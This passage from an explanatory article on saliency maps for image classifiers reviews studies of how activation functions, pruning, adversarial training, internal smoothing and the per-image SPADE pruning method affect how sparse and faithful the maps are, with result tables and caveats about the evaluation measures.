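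The networks in this comparison were also weak classifiers. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60% validation accuracy so that the ReLU networks would not become more accurate than the others, and they left out batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. In separate tests, adding it greatly increased the fine detail in the maps. A vision transformer showed the opposite pattern from the main comparison, with a slightly lower expected frequency for the ReLU version (0.239) than for the version with the smoother GELU (0.248). Smoother activations therefore don't guarantee a smoother map in the networks engineers use.

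### Pruning

Pruning removes a network's least important weights, usually to save memory and computation. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNette. They removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the network.

Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% even with 70% of the weights pruned, but the best level of pruning depended on the saliency method. Raw gradients were sparsest at about 10% pruning and did best at 20% on ROAD, the deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. Integrated gradients hardly improved on ROAD until 30% and did best at 50 to 70%. At those levels, the network's features for the class "parachute" increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures.

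A second study gives less reason to expect sparser maps. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, pruned 10 to 20% of the weights in traffic-sign classifiers. For American signs, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.03, and removing whole filters before training lowered it by up to 0.25. The researchers still judged the pruned networks' maps clearer by eye. By the same index, adversarial training made maps slightly less sparse for American signs and slightly more sparse for German ones.

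On the American signs, deleting the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy faster in most of the pruned networks, which the study presents as evidence of more faithful maps. But the pruned networks may lose accuracy faster when any pixels are deleted. A deletion test is fair for comparing maps of the same network, but comparing different networks requires a baseline for each in which pixels are deleted in random order.

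### Smoothing inside the network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a low-pass filter inside the network. The filter blurs each feature map after the first block of layers. A learned layer then mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the original maps so that it can still use fine detail.

They added the filter to correct a side effect of adversarial training. They measured the largest relative change in a map for a given change in the logits, where lower is better.

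| Data | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Map change per logit change | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Map change per logit change | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
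| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Map change per logit change | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

On ImageNette, the combined method lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points while raising the Gini index by 0.03. Smoothing restored some of the lost stability, but standard training still had the best stability score on all three data sets.

The loss may come partly from the measure. It divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to reduce, and it divides the change in each pixel's score by the original score, which is close to zero for much of a sparse map. Both divisions make a robust network with sparse maps look less stable. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images and compared the maps by SSIM, adversarial training made the maps more stable and smoothing helped further.

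They then showed raw gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students did not know which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification.

| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
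|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the neater maps, but the network they trusted least was the most accurate on both data sets, by about ten percentage points. The other two networks were much harder to attack, but the heatmaps didn't show that. The study also had no task with a right answer, such as predicting what the network would do if part of the image were missing, so it measured how convincing the maps were rather than whether they were faithful.

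### A clear map of a different network

Retraining produces a new network, and the new map is exact only for that network. According to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, robust and standard models may depend on very different sets of features. The linear model above is a small example, where the weights (0.8, 0.4) use both features and the weights (1, 0) use only the first. If the first model is already in use, the second model's map would wrongly suggest that the second feature doesn't matter to it.

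Researchers sometimes use a robust network to study another one. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) uses features from a robust network to describe the images on which a different network fails. The paper states that these features may be attributes of the data rather than part of what the inspected network computes.

A bank or hospital that has not yet chosen its classifier can decide whether a more readable gradient is worth the loss of accuracy. But if an engineer has to explain why a classifier already in use labelled a gas pump "tricycle", they can't get the answer from a retrained one, even if both give the same label.

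### SPADE: pruning for one image

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, try to get a clearer map without replacing the network. Their method prunes a temporary copy of it for a single image:

1. Make altered versions of the image by cropping it, hiding parts of it and changing its colours.
2. Run them through the original network and record each layer's inputs X and outputs Y.
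3. For each layer, find a sparse set of weights W that keeps the squared error ‖W·X − Y‖² as small as possible.
4. Compute a saliency map on the pruned copy.

The original network still makes the predictions, so the pruned copy is a surrogate and its gradient is an edited map. The most precise version takes about 16 minutes per image, and a faster one takes about 3 seconds per image when it processes images in batches.

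Matching a layer's outputs does not guarantee matching gradients. In the three-feature example, x3 is zero, so we can delete its weight without changing any output at x. The map for f then changes from (2, −1, 3) to (2, −1, 0), which happens to equal the gradient times the input. Altered copies of x with other values of x3 would discourage this deletion. In a convolutional network, each weight serves many positions in the image, so pruning can't remove a single pixel in this way.

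Soltani Moakhar and colleagues therefore had to show that the maps apply to the original network. They trained a ResNet50 to give a particular wrong label whenever an image contained a certain emoji, then measured the probability that a map ranked a random emoji pixel above a random pixel elsewhere. Pruning raised this probability from 87.9% to 96.2% for the raw gradient and from 95.7% to 97.1% for guided backpropagation.

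Because they had chosen how much to prune each layer by maximising this kind of score, they also ran insertion and deletion tests on ordinary images, measuring the original network's confidence. With the faster version, the raw gradient's insertion score rose from 29.9% to 34.3% and its deletion score improved from 15.0% to 12.4%. Guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed, and LIME's got worse on both tests. The benefit depends on the saliency method, but for the raw gradient it also holds on the original network.

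In a separate experiment, 24 volunteers looked at artificial images that strongly activate a class's output unit and judged which of two regions in a photograph activated that unit. They picked the expected region in 69.8% of cases with pruning and 56.7% without. Unlike the trust ratings, these judgments could be checked against an answer, but that answer came from another saliency method applied to the original network.

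These results are averages, so a pruned copy may still mislead on a particular image. An engineer can check by covering the marked region with several kinds of fill and rerunning the original network.
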